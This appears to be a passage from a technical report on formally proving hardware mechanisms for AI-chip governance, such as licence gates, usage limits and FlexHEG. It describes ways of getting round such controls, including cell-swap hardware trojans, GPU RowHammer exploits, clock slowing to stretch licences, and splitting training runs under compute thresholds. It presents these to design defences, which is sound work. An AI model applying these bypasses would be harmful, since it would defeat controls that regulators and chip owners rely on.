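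Another option is to prove the synthesis program correct once, for every design it will process. *Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) does this for a Verilog compiler, so properties proved about the Verilog carry over to the netlist. The compiler works inside the theorem prover HOL4 and produces netlists for a class of FPGAs, which are chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. It handles only a small part of Verilog. Some Verilog features make sense only as descriptions of hardware and have no counterpart in ordinary programming languages, a difficulty that *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) takes up.

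Equivalence has a weakness of its own, because it covers only what the circuit does when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the designer of the licence gate keeps a second copy of the budget to protect against glitches:

```
assign enable = (budget != 0) && (budget == budget_copy);
```

Without faults, the two registers are always equal, so a synthesis tool may delete the copy and the comparison as redundant. The smaller netlist is equivalent to the RTL and still satisfies `used <= 4`, but it no longer has this protection against faults.

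lowRISC, the non-profit company that manages OpenTitan, warned about this in a 2026 article. Protective circuits usually rely on redundancy, and synthesis tools are built to remove redundancy. The same happens to masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that power measurements reveal nothing about it. The chip must keep the parts separate, but a synthesis tool may reorder the logic and combine them, since the final result is the same. lowRISC therefore puts barriers in the RTL that synthesis can't optimise across. It then uses a formal tool called CocoAlma to prove, on the netlist, that the parts never combine.

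### Test circuits and layout

After synthesis, engineers usually add circuits that let the factory test each chip. A common kind, the scan chain, connects the chip's registers in series. In test mode, the factory can load any values into the registers, run the chip for a cycle and read out the result.

For the licence gate, a scan chain opens the test-mode bypass mentioned earlier. The original proof doesn't cover this because the scan chain wasn't in the RTL. The equivalence check doesn't cover it either, because engineers run that check with test mode held off so that the netlist matches the RTL. The theorem about the finished netlist therefore also assumes that test mode stays off in the customer's machine. Someone has to prove that software can't turn it on, or make sure the factory permanently disables it before the chip is sold.

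Layout gives every gate a position and connects the gates with metal wires. A separate program then extracts the circuit from the finished layout and compares it with the netlist, which catches missing or crossed wires.

Timing is a separate problem because RTL doesn't model gate delays. In RTL, all the logic between two registers has always settled by the next clock tick. On a chip running at one gigahertz, the signals have a nanosecond to settle, and a path that needs longer can leave the old value or a mixture of bits in the register. Engineers therefore calculate the delay of every path for the worst temperature and voltage that the chip is supposed to tolerate, and the result holds only within the tolerated temperature and voltage range.

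### Manufacture

Most companies that design chips send the finished layout to a foundry they don't own. Someone who intercepts the files, or works at the foundry, could change the circuit. Security researchers call such a change a hardware trojan.

A trojan can be as small as one replaced component. Suppose the designers disabled the power controller's override, described earlier, by wiring `pm_wake` permanently to 0. On the chip, a small standard component called a tie-low cell supplies that 0. If someone replaces it with a tie-high cell, which supplies a 1, the compute unit can run without a licence indefinitely.

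Factory tests are a weak defence against trojans because they look for accidental defects. Many chips test themselves and compress the results into a short signature, which a faulty chip occasionally gets right by chance. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with trojans that exploit this. It also reports that measuring power use or similar effects can typically detect only trojans at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. For an H100, a ten-thousandth is 8 million transistors, or 200 of Petrie's licence blocks. Extra circuits that detect trojans can't guarantee that a chip is free of them either, because the foundry could alter those circuits too.

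Inspectors can instead compare a finished chip with its layout. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues took thousands of electron-microscope images of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and had a program check every standard cell, a small ready-made component that carries out a logic operation. They couldn't modify the chips, so they changed 40 places in the design files and tested whether the program would detect the changes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, it found 37, and the three it missed were all on the 28 nanometre chip. It also flagged about 500 unmodified cells out of more than 1.5 million. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms that someone would have to check.

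It was unclear whether better images would have caught the three missed changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, returned to the same images with an improved detection method, which found all the planted changes. But they also compared every pair of cells that have the same width and different functions, and found some pairs that their method could not tell apart:

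| Process | Changes missed in 2023 | Pairs of cells that look identical |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 5 |

In most of the look-alike pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. The pair in the 40 nanometre process is a tie-low and a tie-high cell, so the images wouldn't reveal the change to `pm_wake`.

To show what such a swap could do, Dorschel and colleagues prepared two layouts of the Ibex processor. Swapping three cells in the 65 nanometre version, or two in the 28 nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Every RTL proof about Ibex's memory protection would remain correct for the RTL but would not apply to a chip made from either altered layout. They didn't manufacture the processors, but the existing images show how most of their cells would look.

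They also suggest that designers find out in advance which cells look alike and tell the synthesis tool not to use them, which has little effect on the chip's size or speed. This works against an attacker who swaps standard cells. If the whole foundry is malicious, it could instead change the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary images don't show. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against an unrestricted attacker of this kind. Leading AI chips use much finer processes than 28 nanometres, so the detection rates above may not apply to them.

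### Faults that software can cause

A chip that matches its layout exactly can still depart from the RTL while it runs, and software alone can make this happen.

One way a physical chip can depart from the proved design is RowHammer, the bit flips in neighbouring memory rows described earlier. In a hardware proof, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. In a real memory chip, each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away and has to be refreshed, and intense activity in nearby rows can make it leak faster. Researchers studied the effect on ordinary computers for a decade before showing it on a GPU's own memory.

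*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such bit flips, eight in total, on an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips of this kind to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a program can reach, giving the attacker's program access to all of the GPU's memory. Attacks before *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found few flips, between 16 and 758 per gigabyte on the A6000. *GPUThor* found about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model and 378,000 on another.

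Nvidia recommended error correction as a defence, which stores extra bits with the data. On these GPUs it can repair one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three wrong bits can go undetected or cause a wrong repair. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. Lin and colleagues took full control of the host computer from an A6000 with error correction switched on. They could also crash this GPU about once an hour.

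They found no bit flips on several other GPUs, including one with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in data-centre accelerators. *GPUHammer* found none on the A100, which also has HBM. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the memory is immune. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory in these GPUs may have different built-in defences that would require a more sophisticated attack.

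The licence gate keeps `budget` in an on-chip register rather than in external memory, so RowHammer can't change it. The record of used licences and the checker's firmware would be at risk if they were in external memory. Gao and Melham's CHERI proof assumes that such corruption never happens.

A proof doesn't need that assumption if it treats external memory as a free input, like the licence record in flash memory discussed earlier. The solver can then return any value for any read, which covers every possible bit flip. The mechanism must check everything it reads, for example with a key kept on the chip, and reject old copies. For a small mechanism this is probably the best solution, because the proof holds however the memory physically behaves. An operating system can't do the same for every program's data without a large overhead.

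Some advocates of provably safe AI think a full answer needs a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Such a model might identify all dangerous access patterns, and a compiler could then translate any program into an equivalent one that avoids them. But a user trying to get round a limit on use would not run the compiler, so the chip itself would have to block the dangerous patterns. A physical model would also need data on each type of memory. The four GPUs on which Lin and colleagues found bit flips are closely related, yet one had about five times as many per gigabyte as another.

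It may be enough to split the problem in two. If a row can disturb its neighbours only after T accesses between refreshes, designers can have the memory count the accesses to each row and refresh the neighbours in time. The digital part is then an ordinary property of the counting circuit:

```
For every row:  G( accesses since neighbours' last refresh < T )
```

A model checker could prove this for all software. Only T would depend on physics, and someone would have to measure it and allow a margin for ageing and differences between chips. Lin and colleagues list this kind of counting among the more principled defences.

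Software can also cause faults by changing the chip's voltage or clock frequency, which many chips let the operating system adjust to save energy. A lower voltage makes gates slower, and a higher frequency gives them less time. All RTL assumes that signals reach their registers before the next clock tick, but this stops being true if either change goes too far. The processor may then store a wrong result or skip a check, even though its logic is correct.

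Hardware can again enforce the remedy: the power controller should accept only combinations of voltage and frequency for which the engineers have checked the timing. It has to check the two together because a low voltage and a high frequency may each be safe but fail in combination. A tool can prove that the controller follows this rule, with the software's requests as free inputs. The proof also has to cover transitions, since raising the frequency before the voltage has risen enough creates a short unsafe period. It still assumes that the voltage regulator delivers the voltage the controller sets.

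### Proofs that include faults

Engineers can also assume that faults will happen and prove that the chip detects them. They add the faults to the model, so the solver can flip bits as well as choose inputs.

Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024), in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, did this for a development version of OpenTitan's Ibex processor. It contains two copies of the processor core. The second repeats the work of the first two cycles later, and a circuit raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Simplified, the property is:

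```
For every program, every n and any single bit flip:
  if there is no alarm in cycles 1 to n + 2,
  the processor's outputs are correct in cycles 1 to n
```

A bounded check can't prove this, because a wrong bit can sit unnoticed in a register for any length of time before it has an effect. Tollec and colleagues instead looked for an inductive invariant. They divided the registers into groups and proved that a single flip can corrupt at most one group unless the alarm goes off. Each of the two cores is a separate group, so if one goes wrong, the other still has the right values and the comparison exposes the difference.

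The proof for the two cores and the comparison circuit covers flips at about 117,000 places and took roughly 25 hours. It applies to the netlist, so it would also reveal if a synthesis tool had deleted a redundant circuit.

The first attempts uncovered two weaknesses. One was that a single register bit switches the alarm on after a reset, and if that bit is 0, the whole protection is off. The proof assumes that it starts at 1. The other was in the register file, which both cores share. A bit flip at any of 172 places could make it deliver the wrong register's contents. Both cores then received the same wrong value, so their outputs matched. In simulations, such faults bypassed the PIN check in six of eight versions of a test program, but none of 122,048 simulated faults got past the signature check in OpenTitan's secure boot, because the boot code has its own protections. OpenTitan adopted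 fixes for both weaknesses, and Tollec and colleagues proved that the repaired register file detects any single flip.

The theorem covers only a single temporary bit flip while the processor is awake. The design can't withstand two well-chosen flips, such as the same one in both cores. Too low a voltage could disturb many paths at once, so the limits on voltage and frequency are still needed. According to Tollec, Jan and Couroussé, follow-up projects deal with several faults at once and with more complex processors.

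A similar theorem could hold for the licence gate with the `budget_copy` register. If a glitch changes `budget` from 000 to 100, the copy is still 000, so `enable` stays at 0. A flip on the `enable` wire itself would give the attacker one free cycle, and flips of the same bit in both registers would give four free cycles. The second register adds only three bits, but *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) notes that duplicating a processor more than doubles the area. That may be acceptable for a small security processor, but not for an entire AI accelerator.

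### Tampering and inspection

A fault model can include one bit flip, or perhaps several, but it can't include an attacker who opens the package and rewires the chip. The theorem applies to one particular state machine, and the chip becomes a different machine once the attacker cuts the `enable` wire and connects the compute unit to the power supply. Proving more properties of the original design wouldn't help, because none of them would apply to the new circuit.

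Protection then has to come from the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if they can visit and only need to know how the chips were used. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes when pierced, and permanently disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the rules. This is necessary if the rules must keep working after an owner openly breaks an agreement.

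Both kinds of enclosure have to let heat out, as much as 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. One enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build than one for each chip, but an attacker who opens it gets many accelerators at once. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate what this would cost per device. If the enclosure protects a limit on use, that cost matters more than whether an attack is possible at all, because an attacker would have to repeat it on many chips. One success would be enough if the enclosure protects a secret key that all chips share.

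Petrie and Aarne also propose three ways to check that the guarantee processor matches its published design. This small, auditable processor would enforce rules on an accelerator's use.

The first defence is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Detailed scans destroy the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample. If 1% of the chips in a large batch contain a trojan and inspectors scan 300, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one bad chip. If only one chip in 10,000 is bad, the chance is about 3%. Random scans can therefore catch large-scale cheating but will probably miss a single altered chip. They also work only if the scan can reveal the change, so the design should avoid the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found. Publishing the design also lets attackers search it for weak points, as *SYNFI* (2022) notes about OpenTitan.

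The second proposal is to run some or all of the checking logic on FPGAs. An FPGA consists largely of identical blocks, which makes irregularities easier to spot. The foundry also doesn't know what circuit the chip will contain. Users can load different but equivalent configurations, so the licence gate may not be in the block where a trojan was planted. But anyone who can replace the configuration can replace the gate, so a fixed circuit has to check each configuration before the FPGA loads it. Vivado and Quartus produce FPGA configurations, so their bugs would matter here, and so would a verified compiler like Lutsig.

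The third is to buy processors from several manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare their outputs. With three processors, two can outvote one that contains a trojan. This catches differences between the chips, but not a mistake in a design that all three share, which an RTL proof can rule out. Petrie and Aarne caution that a single compromised processor might sabotage the accelerator, for instance if the system stops at every disagreement. The circuit that counts the votes also has to be genuine, but it needs only about five gates per output bit, so inspectors could examine it far more thoroughly than the processors.

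## What would an AI accelerator need for such a proof to hold?

An accelerator would need a rule precise enough to state as a formal property, and a design in which a few verified circuits control everything the rule covers. One small circuit could enforce some of the rules proposed for AI chips, but others concern what thousands of chips compute together.

### What the proposed mechanisms would do

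The licence gate is a small version of an offline licence, which unlocks a chip without a network connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an offline licence that lets the chip run at 1% of normal performance after it expires. This would weaken the guarantee, because 100 unlicensed chips could then do the work of one licensed chip.

Another idea is to limit how much data a chip can exchange outside an approved group, since training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. One proposal would allow less than 1 GB/s outside the group, whereas an H100's fast links to other accelerators carry 900 GB/s. But Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so a circuit could enforce the bandwidth limit perfectly and still not prevent the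 training.

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the signer is at most 150 kilometres away. This only proves that the signing key is nearby, so an attacker who extracts the key from a smuggled chip could pass the check by putting the key in any computer near the server. Location checks therefore depend on a proof that the key can't leak.

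Chips could also protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, by decrypting them only inside approved hardware. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) suggests keeping new weights encrypted until the model passes certain safety tests, or letting a customer run a model but not retrain it. A model's answers depend on its weights, so the secrecy property needs an exception for answers, like the one for signatures. The proof could show that the weights affect nothing except the answers, but not how much an attacker can learn about the weights from those answers.

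FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would support all of these rules. It combines the guarantee processor with a tamper-protected enclosure, and authorised parties can update its rules after the chip is sold. In the most secure version Petrie and Aarne describe, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls.

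### The licence gate as a list of proof obligations

The small gate had one compute unit and one `enable` wire. An accelerator has thousands of units, several processors with their own firmware, and connections to several networks. These are the properties that a limit on use would need there, in simplified form:

```
Paths:    G( enable = 0  →  operands have no effect on results )
Writes:   apart from resets and the countdown,
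          only the licence checker can change budget
States:   G( reset or debug or sleep  →  next budget <= budget )
Keys:     keys affect nothing software can see,
          except permitted signatures and ciphertexts
Updates:  G( firmware changes  →  at least k authorised signers
                                  and new version > old version )
Time:     G( next time >= time )
Failure:  G( no valid licence or alarm  →  enable = 0 )
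```

The hardest obligation is probably to show that no path bypasses the security blocks, because this covers the whole accelerator. Petrie would audit the chip's physical layout to check that several security blocks control every path for computing or moving data. A two-copy proof could do much of this check on the RTL. The engineer sets every `enable` signal to 0 and gives the two copies different operands. If their results can ever differ, some path bypasses the gate. The proof doesn't depend on the multipliers being correct, which helps because multipliers are hard to verify.

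The property is much easier to prove if a closed gate forces results to 0. Petrie's blocks instead each perform a small but essential task, such as sending data left or right according to the first bit of an address. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its task, and the chip's overall computation goes wrong. But an attacker may be able to rearrange a workload to tolerate some errors, and a model checker can't prove that the chip is unable to compute anything useful.

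The simplest way to prevent software from writing to `budget` is to give it no address on any bus, so no instruction or DMA request can address it. Otherwise, the proof has to account for processors with very broad access, such as the system processor on Nvidia's GPUs, which "has full access to everything in the GPU" according to a description quoted by Petrie and Aarne. If such a processor can write to `budget`, its firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base.

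An allowance that starts at 0 is safe to reset, because the user only loses whatever allowance remained. Resetting a meter that counts completed work is a problem because it erases the record. FlexHEG's operation counter starts at 0 when the accelerator powers on, so Petrie and Aarne require the power to stay off long enough to erase the memory as well. The old count then no longer matters, because the data it described is gone. An RTL proof can show that only a power cycle clears the counter, but someone has to measure how long the memory retains data without power.

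If a chip signs reports or encrypts data, the proof must cover how it uses its keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting traffic between accelerators with AES-GCM, a standard method that needs a new number for each message. Reusing a number with the same key can let an attacker work out the key. The proof must therefore show that the circuit never does this, even after a reset. Each accelerator would use a single key for everything it sends, so an attacker who breaks into one receiver could also forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it.

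Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography, in which the chip and the licence issuer share 10,000 secret bits. Each licence reveals 50 of them. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker would know about half the bits and would need roughly 2^25 guesses to fake a licence. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt, so the guesses would take about a year. The delay circuit therefore needs a proof too, because software that could skip the delay and make a million guesses per second would need only about 34 seconds.

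FlexHEG would accept new firmware only if k of n parties sign it, for example three governments out of five. Petrie and Aarne's sample code counts each signer once, so one government can't approve an update by signing it three times. But the code doesn't check the version number, and an old release with a known flaw still has valid signatures. The chip therefore needs separate protection against rollback, which Petrie and Aarne list as a requirement.

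Updates also make it harder to say what the theorem covers. If the signers can replace all the firmware, a proof about one version may not apply to the next, and Dalrymple wants updates as often as every ten minutes. One solution is to keep the verified firmware fixed and send new rules, such as a lower limit, as data. The proof would then have to cover every value the data could take. Petrie and Aarne also want licences to state a minimum firmware version, so that an owner who refuses an update eventually can't use the chip. With three-month licences, owners could delay an update by up to three months.

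A licence that expires on a certain date needs a clock. An RTL proof can show that software never turns the clock back, but not that the clock runs at the right speed. If an attacker halves the frequency of the crystal that drives the clock, a 30-day licence lasts 60 days. Limiting the licence to a number of compute-unit cycles avoids this problem, because slowing the count also slows the computing. But then an owner can leave chips idle and save their allowance for later, which a regulator might not want.

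Dalrymple also wants the mechanism to work in a data centre that can receive data but never send any. Petrie's random nonces don't work there, because each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes before it could get a licence. His counter-based version could work, since the issuer can calculate the next number in advance. Each daily licence would permanently use up one bit of memory, so a block would need about 2,000 bits for five years.

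If someone blocks the licence checker, the chip must end up off, which the small gate already ensures by counting down. On a large cluster, this could delay honest users. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run at Meta in which 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If engineers had to turn an accelerator off and on after a fault, Petrie's blocks would start with no allowance and need new licences. Keeping the allowance in permanent memory would avoid the wait for those licences, but the proof would then have to show that nobody can restore an old value.

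*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes governing AI agents through such licences and requires that nothing depend on contacting the licensing authority while a model is running. A chip that needs a new licence after every restart would meet this requirement only if someone authorised to issue licences were on site.

Dalrymple adds obligations that protect the owner from the authorities. The mechanism must never let the authorities secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware they install later, and it may restrict use only under published rules. The proof of secrecy would therefore treat the guarantee processor's firmware as a free input. Secrecy is hard to guarantee under that assumption because the interlock can read everything entering the accelerator. The hardware would have to restrict what the guarantee processor can send out, for example to short certificates in a fixed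 format, because even a harmless-looking certificate could carry a few bits of a secret.

### Where to put the mechanism

The location of the mechanism determines how much of the accelerator the proof has to cover:

| | Block on the accelerator die | Existing security microcontroller | Interlock on the network interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main things to prove | Block, and its control over every compute unit | Firmware, its processor, and the access rights of other processors | Interlock, encryption, and no other route for data |
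| Parts that can have bugs | Arithmetic in the compute units | Arithmetic in the compute units | Inside of the accelerator |
| Help needed | Accelerator designer | Accelerator designer, who signs the firmware | Network hardware maker and data-centre operator |

A block on the die is the best choice for a simple limit on use. It can switch off the compute units directly, and wires inside a chip are harder to tamper with. The block's designers could publish it for anyone to check, but the Paths proof also requires the accelerator's RTL, which companies keep secret. Outside experts would need confidential access to that RTL or have to trust the company's own proof.

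Using an existing microcontroller would be faster because it needs only a firmware update. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. Petrie's firmware design requires a chip that already has firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory. But using an existing microcontroller may require the largest proof. The microcontroller already has other jobs, so the proof has to cover the rest of its firmware or show that the rest can't interfere with the licence code. It also has to show that no other processor on the chip can change the microcontroller's memory.

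The interlock lets engineers treat the accelerator as a black box. Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface the most promising place for outside developers to build one, because operators can replace that component without redesigning the accelerator. The approach works only if all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the interlock. In the Nvidia racks they describe, 72 accelerators exchange data over fast links that bypass the network interface. Another network connects the racks to storage and the internet, and a third handles maintenance.

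The fast links would let one rack work without supervision, but that may be acceptable for a rule about very large training runs. Even if each accelerator performed 5 × 10^15 operations per second, a rack of 72 would take almost nine years to reach 10^26, the size of run that one former US reporting rule covered. The connections to storage and the internet are a bigger problem because an attacker could use them to combine many racks, so they would need interlocks as well. Encrypting all traffic takes little computing power at the network interface but more closer to the compute units. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for its ordinary external connection, 3% for the fast links and 11% for its main memory.

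Ansari compares a slightly different set of designs. Petrie's scattered blocks offer redundancy, but no single enclosure protects them. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. The third and cheapest option is to use the performance counters already on the chip. In Ansari's view it is also the weakest, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

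### Counting operations across many accelerators

A limit on a whole training run needs a count that follows data from chip to chip. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The simplest approach is for each accelerator to keep a running total and send it along with its results, but this counts some work twice. Here is an example with two accelerators, based on one that Petrie and Aarne give:

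| Step | Running total | Log with one entry per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | B: 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, or 3,000 in all |

In FlexHEG, every transmission starts with the sender's whole log. For each accelerator listed, the receiver keeps the larger of the sender's number and its own instead of adding them. A log with entries for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

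The security property is that the log never leaves out work that may have influenced the data:

```
If the data on accelerator i depends on
the first c operations of accelerator s,
then log_i[s] >= c
```

Engineers could prove this by induction. At the start, the memory and the log are empty. When accelerator i computes, every operation increases its own log entry. When it receives data, its new entries are at least as large as both its old ones and the sender's, so they cover everything the combined data depends on. No other step adds data, provided that every transmission passes through an interlock and nobody can forge a log.

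Timing complicates this proof. Suppose A announces 2,000 FLOPs, starts a long transmission and performs 300 more operations before it finishes. The last data sent may depend on work that isn't in the log. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having A announce a higher number in advance, say 2,500, and stop the transmission if the real count exceeds it. The log is then up to 500 too high, but the error doesn't grow as data passes between devices, because receivers take the larger number instead of adding the numbers together.

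The proof also needs an accurate count from each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get one from performance counters, the programs it observes or the accelerator's power consumption. If the interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, none of these sources can be proven correct. It could instead count every accelerator as running at its maximum speed whenever the power is on, which requires only a trustworthy clock and a proven upper bound on speed. At 10^15 FLOPs per second each, 10,000 accelerators would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOPs after 116 days. If they were actually running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would have done only 4 × 10^25 FLOPs by then, so the limit would be secure but unfair to inefficient users.

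Even a perfect counter may not count the whole workload that a rule covers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that a developer can train a model below a threshold and then continue training it in a separate run. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, the first run might use 8 × 10^25 and the second 4 × 10^25. Together they use 1.2 × 10^26, but neither run exceeds the limit. FlexHEG would detect this if the developer loaded the saved model with its log. If the developer instead loaded the model as ordinary outside data, the count would restart at 0 without violating any RTL theorem.

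Petrie and Aarne consider two defences against disguised data. Auditors could inspect outside data and sign its hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the data). Alternatively, the chip could accept only data whose hash is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 per run and a three-month delay, they estimate a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 through a series of runs. The chip can enforce the delay, but only the auditor can judge whether the data is what the developer claims.

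The log also misses some relevant work. If a developer generates a million practice solutions and trains a model on only the best thousand, the operations behind the rejected ones may never enter the log, because nothing from them reaches the final model. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether those operations should count. That can't be determined from the RTL, and neither can whether a FLOP limit is a good way to limit what a model can do.

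Some rules depend on the type of work, for example whether a developer is using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For these rules, software would declare each operation, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample to catch false declarations. If it checks one operation in 192, a developer who falsifies 1,000 operations has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. A proof about the RTL can show that the circuit takes the sample and compares the results, but the 0.5% figure also depends on the developer being unable to predict which operations will be checked.

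This task makes the guarantee processor much harder to verify. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would make it far more powerful than the small cores that engineers have verified together with their firmware. It would probably be better to have a small verified core hold the keys and control the gate, and a faster unverified processor do the recomputation. A bug in the faster processor might then lead to a wrong decision about a workload, but it couldn't expose the keys or change the budget.

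### How much work would it take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate the effort for an independent project to build FlexHEG:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors | 2–4 |
| Design of the guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
| Language for declaring workloads, with checks | about 20 |
| Tools to translate existing programs into it | about 4 |
| Checks for basic rules | 4 |
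| Checks for more sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

The total is between 52 and 92 person-years, or more if the last task grows. The plan for the guarantee processor includes an audit and attacks by a friendly team, but it doesn't mention a formal proof. The proofs on CHERIoT-Ibex and Earl Grey took only months, so a proof of the small core might be a modest addition if the team designed the core for the proof from the start. But those chips are much simpler than an accelerator, and nobody knows how long the Paths proof would take. Engineers would also have to repeat the Paths proof for each new generation, even if they reused the block.

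Building the mechanism into accelerators would take longer than designing it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that companies would need 1 to 4 years to add it to their leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started in October 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for that work between mid-2030 and late 2034. An earlier estimate that Ansari cites is similar, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. Adding components to existing accelerators could take only 2 to 4 years if the components are easy to integrate, but an attacker could disconnect them more easily.

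### Feasible or speculative?

Dalrymple is confident about the digital part. He cites HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can make software completely free of exploitable bugs. He expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, but says much work remains, such as verifying Nvidia's drivers. He is less sure about electromagnetic and physical attacks, but thinks a tamper-responsive enclosure could disable the chip in time.

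In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Nora Ammann argues that companies won't build this technology fast enough on their own. She proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype and show that it works in a realistic environment. This demonstration would answer many doubts about cost, speed and cooling. It couldn't rule out a software bypass, so the programme would also need proofs and testing by determined attackers.

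*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is much more cautious, calling enforcement through chips "highly speculative" and its feasibility and robustness unproven. It also warns that such mechanisms can't work in isolation and that other methods have to check whether the mechanisms are intact. Two years later, Ansari still rates on-chip meters, FlexHEG and off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside rather than gating the accelerator's data path.

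The two sides are partly talking about different things. Athalye's verified security modules support Dalrymple's view for something the size of a licence checker. They don't show that engineers can prove the Paths property for a commercial accelerator, or that its enclosure would withstand an attack by a government. The attacks on VRASED and Sancus_V also give reason to doubt that a proof makes any system completely free of exploitable bugs, since attackers found what the proofs had left out.

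Nobody appears to have published an RTL proof of a licence gate, usage meter or guarantee processor for an AI accelerator, although a chip company could have a private one. Petrie's off-switch paper offers a design, size estimates and a list of attacks with countermeasures, but no proof. The closest work on an accelerator is probably *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), in which AI agents analysed one block of NVDLA, Nvidia's public accelerator design. That block handles configuration requests, not licences.

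NVDLA would be a good place to start, because anyone can read its RTL. A team could add a licence gate to it and try to prove that no operand affects a result while `enable` is 0. If the proof failed, the team would learn which paths are hard to close. If it succeeded, they would have the first real estimate of how much work the same proof might take on a commercial chip.

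## How close are the AI chips now on sale?

Nvidia's current GPUs already contain a boot root of trust, signed firmware and a secret signing key unique to each chip. Petrie's firmware licence would need several of these parts. But Nvidia keeps the RTL secret, so outsiders can't prove anything about the circuits that connect them.

### Inside an Nvidia GPU

The 10 to 40 small processors on a typical Nvidia chip are RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). They run more than 30 control applications, including power management and security. These applications share boot code, an operating system and libraries, so many of them would benefit from a proof about a shared component but would also suffer from a bug in it.

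These parts do most of the security work on an H100:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware that runs next |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the whole GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Decrypts incoming data, wipes memory and probably signs attestation reports |
| Copy engines | Move data and encrypt whatever leaves protected memory |

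Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successor, Blackwell, start up:

1. The FSP boots from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power.
2. The driver on the host computer sends the FSP the address of a small loader, along with a hash, a signature and the public key for checking that signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the loader, which checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.

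Since the driver supplies the public key, a valid signature isn't enough. An attacker who controls the driver could sign a malicious loader with their own key and send both. The FSP also has to compare the key with something fixed in the chip:

```
G( loader runs  →  signature valid for key
                   and hash(key) = value fixed in the chip )
```

The chip presumably does this, because Nvidia signs the firmware and intends the FSP to reject anything else. But the code that would confirm this is in the closed boot ROM.

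The FSP also lets software read and change settings, called knobs, without new firmware. These control functions such as error correction and the fast links between GPUs. A limit on use could become another knob, and a proof would then have to show that only a valid licence can change it. The existing knobs matter too, since an attacker planning a RowHammer attack would want to turn off error correction.

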